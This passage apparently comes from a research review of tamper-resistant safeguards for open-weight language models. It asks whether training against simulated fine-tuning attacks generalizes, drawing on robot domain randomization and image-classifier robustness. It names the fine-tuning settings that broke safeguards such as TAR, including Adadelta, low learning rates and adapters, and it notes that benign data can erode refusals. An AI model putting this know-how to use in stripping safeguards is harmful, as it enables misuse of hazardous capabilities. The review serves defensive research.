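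The bound for infinitely many worlds has a similar problem with ν. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 physical quantities for their puck-pushing arm. Suppose a simulation counts as close to the real arm only if every quantity falls within an interval covering half its range. If the quantities were drawn independently, ν would be 1 in 2⁹⁵, and dividing by it would make the bound about 4 × 10²⁸ times larger. The real arm still succeeded in 89% of trials, presumably because most quantities had little effect on the task.

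The conditions matter, however. Chen and colleagues give an example in which domain randomization fails in a world it was trained on. With T = 100, there are 405 worlds and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 0.5 in every world. The second gives less than 0.25 in 404 worlds and 1 in the last. Trying the second action once loses more than 0.25 in each of the 404 worlds, or more than 101 in total, and could gain at most 50 in the last world. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it. In the last world, this policy scores 50 out of 100, despite perfect training and unlimited memory. Its average was high because the failing world made up only 1 in 405 of the sample.

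The assumption that reality belongs to the simulated set is the hardest to defend. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), discussing OpenAI's robot hand, argues that any successful policy must generalize outside the set of simulations it was trained on. According to Chen and colleagues, Jiang showed in 2018 that transfer can be hard even when the simulator is nearly correct, with errors in only a fixed number of state-action pairs.

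Later theory makes the same assumption. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study methods that first fit the distribution of simulators to recordings from the real system. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true physical settings as the recordings accumulate. The proof requires that some settings of the simulator reproduce reality exactly, that the simulator gives every recorded movement a positive probability, and that no other distribution of settings would explain the data equally well. More recordings will not add a term that the simulator lacks, such as one for a motor's delay.

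### What meta-learning bounds add

Theorems about meta-learning are closer to safeguard training, because each sampled condition is itself a training problem. They add a second level of sampling, since training covers only some of the possible tasks and only some of the data for each. *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (2022) describes the usual setting, in which all the tasks share a "task environment", meaning a distribution over tasks and a data distribution for each task. The aim is to bound the difference between the training loss and the expected loss on unseen data. For a safeguard, each kind of simulated fine-tuning run would be a task and P would be the environment.

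*Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2021) proves a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/(mn), where m is the number of tasks and n is the number of examples of each. The proof assumes strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single lowest point. The paper cites an earlier bound for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. At that rate, a developer would need four times as many tasks to halve the bound.

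Strong convexity is a particularly awkward assumption for studying safeguards, because it implies that a safeguard could delay an attacker but never stop one. If the attacker's loss were strongly convex, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate would approach the lowest point from any starting weights, and the remaining distance would shrink by at least a constant factor at each step.

The bound also depends on what counts as a task. TAR's biosecurity training simulated 750 runs, but the hazardous text in them came from only two datasets. If a developer treats these datasets as a sample from all the biology text an attacker might use, m is 2. A bound proportional to 1/√2 guarantees almost nothing about a third dataset, although TAR resisted one in its developers' tests. The developers also picked the two datasets deliberately, whereas the theorems require random draws.

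The standard bounds cover new tasks only if they come from the same environment as the training tasks. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) identifies this as the key assumption, then analyses the case where the new task comes from a different environment. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) presents a bound with an extra term for how closely the tasks are related. This term does not vanish even with unlimited tasks and data.

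A simpler bound shows why such a term remains. If harm always lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[H] + \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

where A ranges over all possible events. If 30% of users train adapters and no simulated run did, the last term is at least 0.3. With a failure rate of 1% under P, the bound on the failure rate under Q can't be lower than 31%. More simulated runs make the estimate of the first term more precise and leave the second unchanged.

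### Smoothness between modifications

To go beyond the sampled set, a proof needs an assumption about how harm at one modification constrains harm at another. The simplest is smoothness. Suppose d(m, m′) measures the distance between two modifications and harm never changes by more than L per unit of distance:

$$H(m') \;\le\; H(m) + L\,d(m, m')$$

One safe run then gives an upper bound on the harm of every run near it. If L is 0.1 and a tested run causes no harm, any run within two units of it causes harm of at most 0.2.

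L is hard to know outside the sampled region. In the developers' tests, TAR's biology model scored 25% on the hazardous questions at both of the simulated learning rates. An estimate of L from those two results would be zero, which predicts a score of 25% at a tenth of the lower rate, but the actual score was 60%. To be consistent with all three scores, L would have to be at least 35 percentage points for each factor of ten in the learning rate, which is too large to support much extrapolation.

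Another possible assumption is that harm rises steadily with the strength of the attack, so a model that resists the strongest run also resists all weaker ones. This is plausible for run length, at least on average, but it only lets us infer protection against shorter runs from protection against longer ones. The learning-rate results contradict the assumption for step size, since smaller steps did more damage.

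Optimizers and datasets raise a further problem because they have no natural distance. One option is to compare the weights that two runs end with, so that AdamW and Adadelta count as close if they lead to nearly the same model. Standard smoothness assumptions give a weak result here. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in the weights, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η can stretch the distance between two models by a factor of at most 1 + ηβ. After t steps, the limit is

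$$(1 + \eta\beta)^t$$

With ηβ = 0.1, this is about 450 after 64 steps and about 5 × 10²⁰ after 500, so the bound, though valid, allows almost any outcome.

Real training is usually more stable. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied networks, slightly changed the copies' weights, and trained each original and its copy on the same data in the same order. Changing even one weight at the start of training made a randomly initialised image classifier end up as a meaningfully different network. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, and the distance between copies did not grow exponentially.

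That is encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from a pre-trained model, but the results don't give a usable value of L. Stability varied greatly between tasks, and some language models became less stable with more pre-training. Kwok and colleagues also measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between two trained networks, to gauge whether they had reached different solutions. This rise had little or no correlation with the distance between the weights in fine-tuned language models, so distance may be a poor guide to how differently two models behave. The experiments did not measure safeguards.

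A more ambitious guarantee would cover every set of weights within some distance r of the released model. It would hold for any optimizer, dataset or adapter, and even for pruning, as long as the weights moved by no more than r. But most safeguards start from an ordinary model that still has the hazardous knowledge, so r must be smaller than the distance between that model and the released one. Otherwise the guarantee would include the unprotected model and be false. To allow a large r, the developer would have to move the weights a long way from the original model, which would probably reduce ordinary ability.

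### Proofs about fine-tuning itself

No one has proved that deep networks satisfy a smoothness condition strong enough to guarantee that protection against simulated fine-tuning runs extends to unsimulated ones. Existing proofs instead concern how the curvature of the loss slows training.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyse linear models through the condition number, which is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is large, so they train a model to have a large ratio on harmful tasks while keeping it useful for others. Their theory covers only linear models, and for deep networks they report experiments.

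In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of analysis to deep networks. They show that, under assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, greater curvature forces an ordinary user to take smaller steps and therefore more of them. The argument does not rely on a list of simulated attacks, so it can cover datasets and optimizers that the developer never tried. However, it uses worst-case rates for a given curvature, and a particular loss may be easier to minimise. In their experiments, varying the learning rate defeated ten earlier safeguards, including TAR.

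Their guarantee covers people who fine-tune the model without trying to defeat the protection. They also prove that a determined attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of these methods, including their own, with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. The work therefore helps with the average-case question about accidental damage but gives a largely negative answer to the worst-case question.

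Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing all the hazardous information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will resist tampering. Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a, that receives an input x of either −1 or +1 and outputs ax. The correct answer is x. If the model is released with a = 0, its output is always zero and contains no information about the answer. But the loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so a single gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1, where every answer is correct.

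In experiments with language models, they also found that two sets of weights that compute the same function can relearn at very different speeds. Tests of a released model's behaviour therefore can't establish its resistance to relearning. Removing information may still slow an attack, but a proof of resistance has to address how the attack changes the weights.

The same paper says a proof would have to provide a certificate, which is a lower bound on the number of updates an attack needs. A certificate can apply to a single attack with a specified optimizer, learning rate and set of trainable weights, or to a family of attacks, in which case it must hold for the fastest one. It would cover adapters that were never simulated if it applied to a family that included them, but not if it applied only to one simulated run. Nobody has produced a certificate for a large language model and a realistic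 family of attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes verifiable mathematical security boundaries as conceptually promising for open-weight models but notes that no one has yet demonstrated them at frontier scale.

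## How far does the evidence from robots apply to model safeguards?

No theorem guarantees protection outside the sampled conditions, for robots or for language models, so the robot results are only evidence by analogy. The strength of the analogy depends on why randomized simulation worked for robots and whether the same reasons apply to a model that anyone can retrain.

### A simulation with no physics to get wrong

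Safeguard developers have an easier job than roboticists in one respect, because they can simulate a modification more accurately. A simulated robot hand replaces tendons and soft fingertips with equations that omit some of their effects, whereas a simulated fine-tuning run actually trains a copy of the model on real text. A user who later fine-tunes the model with the same settings and software, on the same data in the same order, should end up with nearly the same weights.

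Tan and colleagues had to take a Minitaur robot apart and measure its delays before they could add those delays to their simulator. By contrast, a developer who notices that none of the simulated runs involved training an adapter can add some that do, and they will be accurate from the start. The simulated runs can still leave out settings that the developer doesn't think of or doesn't have the computation to run, and they can still be too short. TAR's simulated runs lasted 64 steps. Simulating the 500 steps used in its developers' tests would take about eight times as much computation per run, and simulating 10,000 steps about 156 times as much.

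The advantage has limits. TAR's own trainer and the standard Hugging Face trainer gave different results under the same nominal settings, so software details can matter as much as a named setting. The first-order approximation also means that accurately simulating a run doesn't guarantee an accurate update to the original weights.

Roboticists can also measure the robot they are preparing for, whereas safeguard developers have to finish before anyone modifies the model. Developers can't learn what an attacker will do with the new model from public repositories, which only show what ordinary users did with earlier ones.

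### The physical world does not search for weaknesses

The friction of a table stays the same however well a policy copes with it. In the earlier notation, the distribution Q of real conditions doesn't depend on the weights θ. An attacker chooses a modification after seeing the weights:

$$m^*(\theta) = \arg\max_{m \in M} H(m(\theta))$$

If the developer changes the model's weights to block one fine-tuning run, the attacker can switch to another. Against TAR, for example, the attacker can change the optimizer from AdamW to Adadelta.

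The same success rate therefore means different things in the two fields. The robot arm of Peng and colleagues pushed the puck to its target in 89% of trials, a good result for a robot because a failed push affects only that trial. An attacker, however, can keep trying to break a safeguard and needs to succeed only once. If a safeguard held in 89% of independent fine-tuning runs, an attacker who tried ten runs would have a 69% chance of breaking it at least once, and one who tried twenty would have a 90% chance.

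### The safeguard cannot adapt after release

Much of the robots' success depended on policies with memory, and the theorems of Chen and colleagues also depend on memory. A released model has no equivalent of this memory, because the developer chooses one set of weights before learning which modification will come. The model is therefore like the policy without memory in the two-button example.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights that contain the safeguard. When Akkaya and colleagues erased their policy's memory in the middle of a trial, the policy recovered because the weights that let it adapt were intact. The robot equivalent of fine-tuning away a safeguard would be retraining the network between trials to make it drop the cube, and the experiments offer no evidence about how the policy would respond.

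Self-destructing models are a partial exception, because harmful fine-tuning should damage their general ability. But the developer sets that reaction in advance, and an attacker who has the weights can look for a fine-tuning run that avoids it.

### Ordinary developers are the closer match

Ordinary developers weaken safeguards only by accident, so their modifications are much closer than an attacker's to the changes a robot faces. Training against simulated modifications might help safeguards withstand developers' changes even if it fails against attackers.

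Fine-tuning on general-purpose data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five random seeds, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the model fulfilled after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations, and further passes either raised it more or left it at the higher level.

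Minor changes in the setup affected the size of the increase. After four passes on Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference may come from randomness in the model's answers, since scores varied even when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model repeatedly. Making generation more random raised the Llama models' average harmfulness but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. A developer who fine-tunes once and tests once could easily misjudge how much safety the model has lost.

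The training data mattered more than the training procedure. The researchers had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers with the same procedure. This did far less damage to safety than training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after one pass through the data, then ended slightly below its starting level. New content or a new style in the data seems to weaken refusals, although this experiment used only one model.

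*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a small share of the weights. If refusals depend on how an answer begins, training a model to begin its answers differently could weaken refusals even if the training data contains nothing harmful. A model trained on its own answers would mostly keep its old openings, which fits the result above.

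Some harmless data also weakens safety more than other harmless data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes 2024 work by He and colleagues, who picked out harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on them weakened safety. According to Fraser and colleagues, the most damaging examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematics. Someone building a mathematics tutor could therefore choose damaging data by accident, and an attacker could choose it deliberately.

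These findings suggest that a simulation of harmless fine-tuning by ordinary users should vary the data most of all. Roboticists learned that randomization helps when it covers features that differ in reality, and here the data appears to be the most important one. A developer could fine-tune on many harmless datasets, mostly with adapters, in roughly the proportions seen in public repositories. Unlike attackers, ordinary users won't change their habits to defeat the safeguard.

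The analogy is imperfect even here. Errors in a simulator can make a robot's task harder or easier, whereas harmless fine-tuning made the models less safe in every combination that Fraser and colleagues tried. The damage can also build up when one developer fine-tunes a model that another has already modified, while a robot policy starts each trial with the same weights.

There is little direct evidence on whether training against simulated attacks protects a model's safeguards from harmless fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues tested only models with ordinary safety training, and the TAR developers' test of harmless adaptation covered only economics.

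### Image classifiers face an attacker who searches

Unlike the physical world, someone attacking a safeguard searches for a weakness and changes the model's weights. Research on image classifiers helps to separate these two effects, because the attacker there searches for the most damaging small change to a picture while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

The standard defence, adversarial training, also has two loops. For each training image, the inner loop takes several gradient steps to find a change that makes the classifier mislabel it, and the outer update trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. Developers usually simulate one kind of change. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel. An L2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes. An L1 limit caps the sum of the changes' absolute sizes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot. Other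 attacks bend the image, shift its colours or add artificial weather.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers against five kinds of change and tested each classifier on all five, at 32 combinations of kind and strength. Training against one kind sometimes made a classifier more vulnerable to another. Training against strong elastic distortions, which warp the picture, generally improved accuracy on strong elastic distortions and lowered it on every other kind of change.

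In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the same researchers then built a test from six kinds of attack that defenders were not supposed to train on. A score of 100 means that a classifier does as well against an attack as one trained specifically against it. L2 training raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7, so a good deal of protection transferred. Training against L2 and L∞ noise together took twice the computation and reached 50.9. Training against stronger L∞ noise could reduce protection against the unforeseen attacks. As the maximum strength rose from 4 to 32, the score against those six attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, even though the score against L∞ noise itself rose from 72.1 to 88.1.

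Kang and colleagues also compared random distortions, like those found in nature, with the same distortions optimized to cause errors, as an adversary would do. Random fog and snow barely affected the classifiers, but the optimized versions made them confidently wrong. In the snow examples, optimization made the flakes fainter, yet this lighter snow exposed weaknesses better than heavy random snow.

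AugMix, a method that trains on randomly mixed alterations of each image, comes closest to domain randomization. It raised the score on the six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. L2 training scored much higher, but it used a smaller set of image classes, so the two results are only roughly comparable. Random variation gave a little protection against an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

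### Why protection against several attacks can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that some conflicts between defences are unavoidable. In their example, the label is either +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each weakly correlated with it.

Suppose each of 10,000 weak features has an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An L∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 moves the sum's average to −200, and its sign is then right only 2% of the time, while the strong feature changes by only 0.04. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the weak features' sum by only 2.

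A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attacker but fails against the L1 attacker, and one that relies on the weak features does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do better than guessing on average across these two attacks. No one has shown that safeguards face the same kind of conflict, though the test results suggest they might. TAR's biology safeguard resisted steps of the size simulated in training but failed against small ones, while SOPHON resisted plain optimizers but failed against those that enlarge small steps.

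Testing attack settings separately can miss failures that appear when they are combined. In one experiment, a classifier trained against both L∞ noise and rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker chose whichever was worse for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. TAR's developers almost always changed one setting at a time, so their tests may have missed failures of this sort.

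The other problem is that a defence can block the attacker's search without removing the weakness. On a simple set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained against three kinds of noise seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks that follow gradients, but it had learned to leave them without useful gradients. Attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about 50%. TAR may have learned to create a different obstacle, in which the attacker's early training steps damage the model, and a new learning-rate schedule got past it.

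### Broader protection, and a stronger attack

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, had more success by training against a broader set of changes. They measured the distance between two images by comparing their activations inside a neural network, a measure that matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. The inner loop searched for any damaging change within a fixed perceptual distance.

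They tested the result on photographs from 100 classes, using five kinds of attack: L∞ noise, L2 noise, spatial shifts, recolouring and changes to JPEG-compressed data. The table gives accuracy under the worst of the five attacks for each image, and under the researchers' own strongest perceptual attack.

| Training | Unaltered images | Worst of five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
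| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 noise | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| One of the five attacks, drawn at random at each step | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet it did far better than training on attacks picked from the five at random, which is the approach most like TAR's. Training can therefore protect against kinds of attack it never included. But the perceptual attack cut accuracy to 2.4%, even though training had included a faster, weaker version of it.

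Random drawing can do better than it does in the table. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) compared it with training on the worst of four known attacks for each image. Random drawing reached 30.8% worst-case accuracy after about 13 hours of training, while training on the worst attack reached 37.4% after about 61 hours. The datasets and attack strengths differ from those in the table, so these results don't contradict it.

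Laidlaw and colleagues could use a single measure of distance between images to cover many kinds of attack, because an attacker who wants a change to go unnoticed must keep the picture looking the same. Safeguard developers lack this advantage, since someone who modifies a language model can change the weights as much as they like, provided the model remains useful.

### Recent results with image classifiers

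The gap between average and worst-case protection remains large. Dai and colleagues tested a classifier trained on L2 noise against twelve kinds of attack, eleven of them new to it. Its average accuracy was 44.25%, but accuracy fell to 0.10% when the attacker could pick the most damaging of the twelve for each image.

They reduced the gap by penalising the classifier when an altered image moved its raw outputs far from those for the original. In a test with L2 noise and three unseen attacks, this penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 1.2% to 31.3% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points. Over the twelve attacks, worst-case accuracy with a weaker version of the penalty was only 5.9%. Protection against unseen attacks thus depends heavily on how many kinds of attack the attacker can choose from.

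Dai and colleagues assume that a defender can update the classifier as new attacks appear, and most of their work is about updating it without losing earlier protection. The developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

Papers from 2026 report progress without closing the gap:

- *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. Compared with tests on L∞ noise alone, their robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower on average over several kinds of noise and 23.5 points lower in the worst case.
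- *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised subnetworks. It kept 39.65% accuracy on 100 classes of photograph under the worst of L1, L2 and L∞ noise, about two points more than the best earlier method it was compared with.
- Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, found that joint training still traded one protection for another. One earlier method kept 25.5% accuracy under L∞ noise and 2.9% under colour changes, while another kept 4.7% and 30.3%. Their own method, which sends different kinds of attack to different parts of the network, reached 13.6% and 37.4%.

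The most favourable recent result comes from *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a method that cleans an image before classifying it. Tuned on L∞ noise, it kept 65% accuracy under L1 noise and 74% under L2 noise on a standard set of small images. All three are forms of pixel noise, so the result is weak evidence about warping or recolouring. The cleaning step would also be of little use in an open-weight model, because anyone running the model could leave it out. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes existing approaches as bringing limited gains against diverse attacks.

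An attacker who searches for changes that break a safeguard can therefore defeat much of the protection that looks good on average, even when the weights stay fixed and only small changes are allowed. Attackers of open-weight models can also change the weights, and they aren't limited to small changes.

### Which robot findings carry over

| Finding from robots | Ordinary fine-tuning | Deliberate attack |
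|---|---|---|
| Varied training can prepare a system for some unsampled conditions | Plausible, but barely tested | True of some runs, but the attacker can choose others |
| An important effect missing from training can cause failure | Carries over | Carries over, and the attacker can look for the omission |
| Measurements of real conditions improve the training distribution | Carries over, using records of how people adapt models | Weak, because attackers can change their methods in response |
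| Memory lets a policy adjust to new conditions | Does not carry over | Does not carry over |
| A high success rate is useful even with occasional failures | Carries over | Does not carry over when one success is enough |
| Too much variation can reduce performance | Likely, given the ability that existing safeguards cost | Likely, for the same reason |

The robot evidence gives some reason to expect that training safeguards against simulated fine-tuning could make accidental damage to them rarer, but very little reason to expect it to stop a determined attacker. Even the first conclusion needs a test like the ones roboticists run on hardware. Developers would finalize a safeguard, give the model to people with many different harmless projects, and measure its safety and usefulness after each person had fine-tuned it in their own way.

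## Does wider or adversarial sampling help?

Some direct evidence suggests that a wider training distribution helps. Tamirisa and colleagues trained their biosecurity safeguard with and without simulated two-stage runs, which switch from harmless to hazardous text. After two-stage attacks, the version trained without these runs answered 58.7% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 29.7% for the version trained with them. Adding the runs also lowered the average over all 26 test runs from 44.9% to 35.2%. With only the initial safeguard and no simulated runs, the average was 61.6%.

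### Repair or generalization?

Tamirisa and colleagues call this result "targeted patching", and they added the two-stage run to close a gap they already knew about.

Even with the patch, training never included the exact sequence that the safeguard learned to resist. The simulated run lasted 64 steps and started on harmless text, while the attack lasted 500 steps and started on hazardous text.

The added run may have helped because it gave the model its only simulated training on harmless text. TAR measures its loss at points along each run, so a run that starts on harmless text and switches after about 43 steps also contains shorter runs on harmless text alone. If this explanation is right, the safeguard learned to withstand harmless text at the start of a run, and the protection carried over to the end of the attack, a longer run whose last 300 steps use harmless text.

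Results against other attacks improved too. Excluding the two tests with two-stage runs, the average over the remaining 24 fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the total improvement. Tamirisa and colleagues give only the averages, so it isn't clear which of the 24 improved.

The comparison also leaves out general ability, which falls when tamper resistance is given more weight in training. The added run may have had a similar effect.

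Even with the added run, the safeguard still failed against adapters, Adadelta, warm restarts and a low learning rate. These all change how the weights are updated, whereas the added run changed only the training text. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work could easily fix the weaknesses to adapters and unfamiliar learning rates by adding them to training in the same way. They may be right, but once training includes adapters, a test with adapters no longer measures generalization. A more informative experiment would add adapters to training and test whether resistance to Adadelta improves.

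### The cost of sampling more settings

TAR's biosecurity training used 750 simulated runs, or about 125 for each of its six configurations. If it had spread them evenly over the 864 combinations of settings in its developers' tests, each would have received an average of 0.87 runs. If it had drawn combinations at random, about 42% would never have come up. Training would need roughly 8,400 runs for a 95% chance of drawing every combination at least once, and 108,000 runs to give each one 125.

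How much this matters depends on whether failures come from single settings or from combinations. In 750 random draws from the 864, each optimizer would come up about 188 times, each learning rate 250 times and adapters 375 times. Any particular pair of settings, such as Adadelta with harmless text, would come up at least 47 times on average. So 750 runs may be plenty if a safeguard that resists one run with Adadelta also resists most others, but they are far too few if it can fail for one exact combination of six settings.

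Existing tests suggest that combinations of settings matter to some extent. Training on harmless text left TAR's safeguard intact under the developers' schedule, but largely broke it when Qi and colleagues used a different schedule and twice as many steps. Nobody has measured how often failures depend on three or more settings at once.

If each of the 108,000 runs lasted 500 steps instead of 64, the simulated attacks would take 54 million steps, 1,125 times as many as TAR used. Those steps would require about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations at the rate Qi and colleagues estimated for an attack on this model. Pretraining a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Thorough sampling of even this short list could therefore take more computation than training a similar model from scratch.

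More variety also makes each combination count for less in training. With 864 equally likely combinations, each accounts for only 0.12% of the average that training minimises. A single set of weights also may not be able to resist every modification at once, just as robot policies sometimes became cautious or failed to learn when their training ranges were too wide.

### Widening ranges and weighting the worst run

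A developer with a fixed number of runs can choose them more carefully. One approach is to adapt automatic domain randomization, which widened the range of simulated conditions for OpenAI's robot hand only while the policy kept succeeding. A safeguard's simulated attacks could start at eight steps and get longer whenever the safeguard still held at the last step. The range of learning rates could widen in both directions by the same rule.

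This works for quantities that have an order, but it gives no guidance about which optimizer or dataset to add next, because those have no natural order. A developer could add new optimizers and datasets one at a time from a list, but would still have to decide what to put on it.

Another approach gives more weight to the runs that do the most damage. If $L_i$ is the harm after configuration i and $w_i$ is its share of the training, the developer can update the shares by

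$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\gamma L_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\gamma L_j}}$$

where γ sets how quickly the weight shifts. Suppose three configurations start with equal shares and cause harm of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. With γ = 2, one update raises the share of the most harmful configuration from 33% to 71%. A rare failure then no longer disappears into the average.

To use this rule, the developer needs an up-to-date estimate of the harm from every configuration, which requires more simulated runs. The rule can also focus training on an attack that no acceptable change to the weights would stop, reducing the model's ordinary ability. For image classifiers, training on the worst of four attacks worked better than training on randomly drawn ones but took almost five times as long. A safeguard might benefit too, but the worst configuration would still be chosen only from those on the developer's list.

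### Longer attacks, reused many times

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* presents PATCHER, a method that spends its computation on a few long attacks. It protects refusals and works in three stages:

1. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps, changing every weight. It records the total change in the weights, δ, which the paper calls the attack vector.
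2. The program returns to the original weights θ and makes 1,000 updates on safe answers, minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta+\delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta)$, where L is the loss on those answers. The model therefore learns to answer safely both with and without δ.
3. It repeats the cycle 15 times, with a new attack each time.

PATCHER needs 4,500 simulated steps in total, compared with 48,000 for TAR. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER training took 2.25 hours, while ordinary safety training took 1 hour.

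The main tests lasted 2,000 steps, nearly seven times as long as the simulated attacks, and mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 mathematics problems. The learning rate and batch size were the same as in the simulation. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO. The simulated attacks had used other examples from BeaverTails but none from the other two datasets. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered after the attack, averaged over three sets of requests.

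| Attack data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 51% | 55% | 88% | 21% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 56% | 58% | 85% | 35% |
| Toxic-DPO | 57% | 58% | 89% | 48% |

Compared with ordinary safety training, PATCHER reduced harmful answers by 59% after attacks using the familiar dataset, 38% after attacks using PKU-SafeRLHF and 16% after attacks using Toxic-DPO. Some protection extended to new data, but most of it disappeared with Toxic-DPO, the least familiar dataset. On AdvBench, one of the three sets of requests, the model trained with PATCHER answered 71% of requests after the Toxic-DPO attack, only five points below the model with ordinary safety training.

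TAR's poor scores warrant caution because they come from PATCHER's own run of TAR on a small model with no earlier refusal training. TamperBench had already shown that TAR's recommended settings transfer badly between models.

Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps greatly improved protection, and further lengthening brought smaller gains. PATCHER's developers offer a partial theory. Their training follows an approximate gradient, and they bound its relative error, to first order in the learning rate η, by

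$$\eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{test} + M_+ G\,(T_{test} - T_{train})\big)$$

T is the number of attack steps in testing or training, $M_-$ and $M_+$ bound the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and G bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Longer simulated attacks shrink the second term. The first term remains even when the training and test attacks have the same length, because it comes from the first-order shortcut.

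The bound fits the experiment only loosely. Against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps shrinks the second term by just 13%, which gives little reason to expect a large gain. The bound also falls at a constant rate, whereas the gains levelled off. PATCHER suggests that differences between the simulated data and the attacker's data dominate at that point. The theorem can't address this because it assumes that the simulation and the attacker use the same data and learning rate.

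Replacing the attack vector every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 also reduced the share of harmful answers on AdvBench after a BeaverTails attack, from 18.2% to 8.8%. Simulating more attack runs therefore improved resistance to new runs of a familiar kind.

PATCHER also gave some protection against adversarial prompts, although none of the simulated attacks had used them. Three methods of writing such prompts succeeded 54%, 12% and 96% of the time against ordinary safety training, and 15%, 2% and 54% against PATCHER. The protection thus transferred to another kind of attack, though one that is easier to resist in one respect, because prompts don't change the safeguard's weights.

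### An adversary that learns

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) uses a second neural network as the adversary. This network takes the defended model's internal activations as input and outputs the weights of a harmful LoRA adapter. Training alternates between the two networks, so the adversary learns to produce more damaging adapters while the defended model learns to stay safe with these adapters attached.

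When a network generates the adapter weights directly, the simulation doesn't depend on a list of optimizers, learning rates and schedules. Any procedure an attacker uses to train an adapter produces a set of adapter weights, and the network could in principle generate similar ones. In practice, the simulation covers only the adapters that this one network has learned to produce. It also leaves out full-parameter fine-tuning, which can make changes that no adapter of that size can express.

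*AntiDote* reports tests on 52 attacks, including adversarial prompts, manipulation of internal activations and direct changes to the weights. The method was up to 27.4% more robust than other safeguards, but that figure comes from the most favourable comparison and covers very different kinds of attack. The result is good evidence that a learned adversary can improve a safeguard, but it doesn't show how well the safeguard resists fine-tuning unlike the generated adapters. Image classifiers trained against a broad perceptual attack, for example, still failed against a stronger version of it.

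### Filtering the pretraining data

Some developers don't simulate attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model by removing documents related to biological threats before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens.

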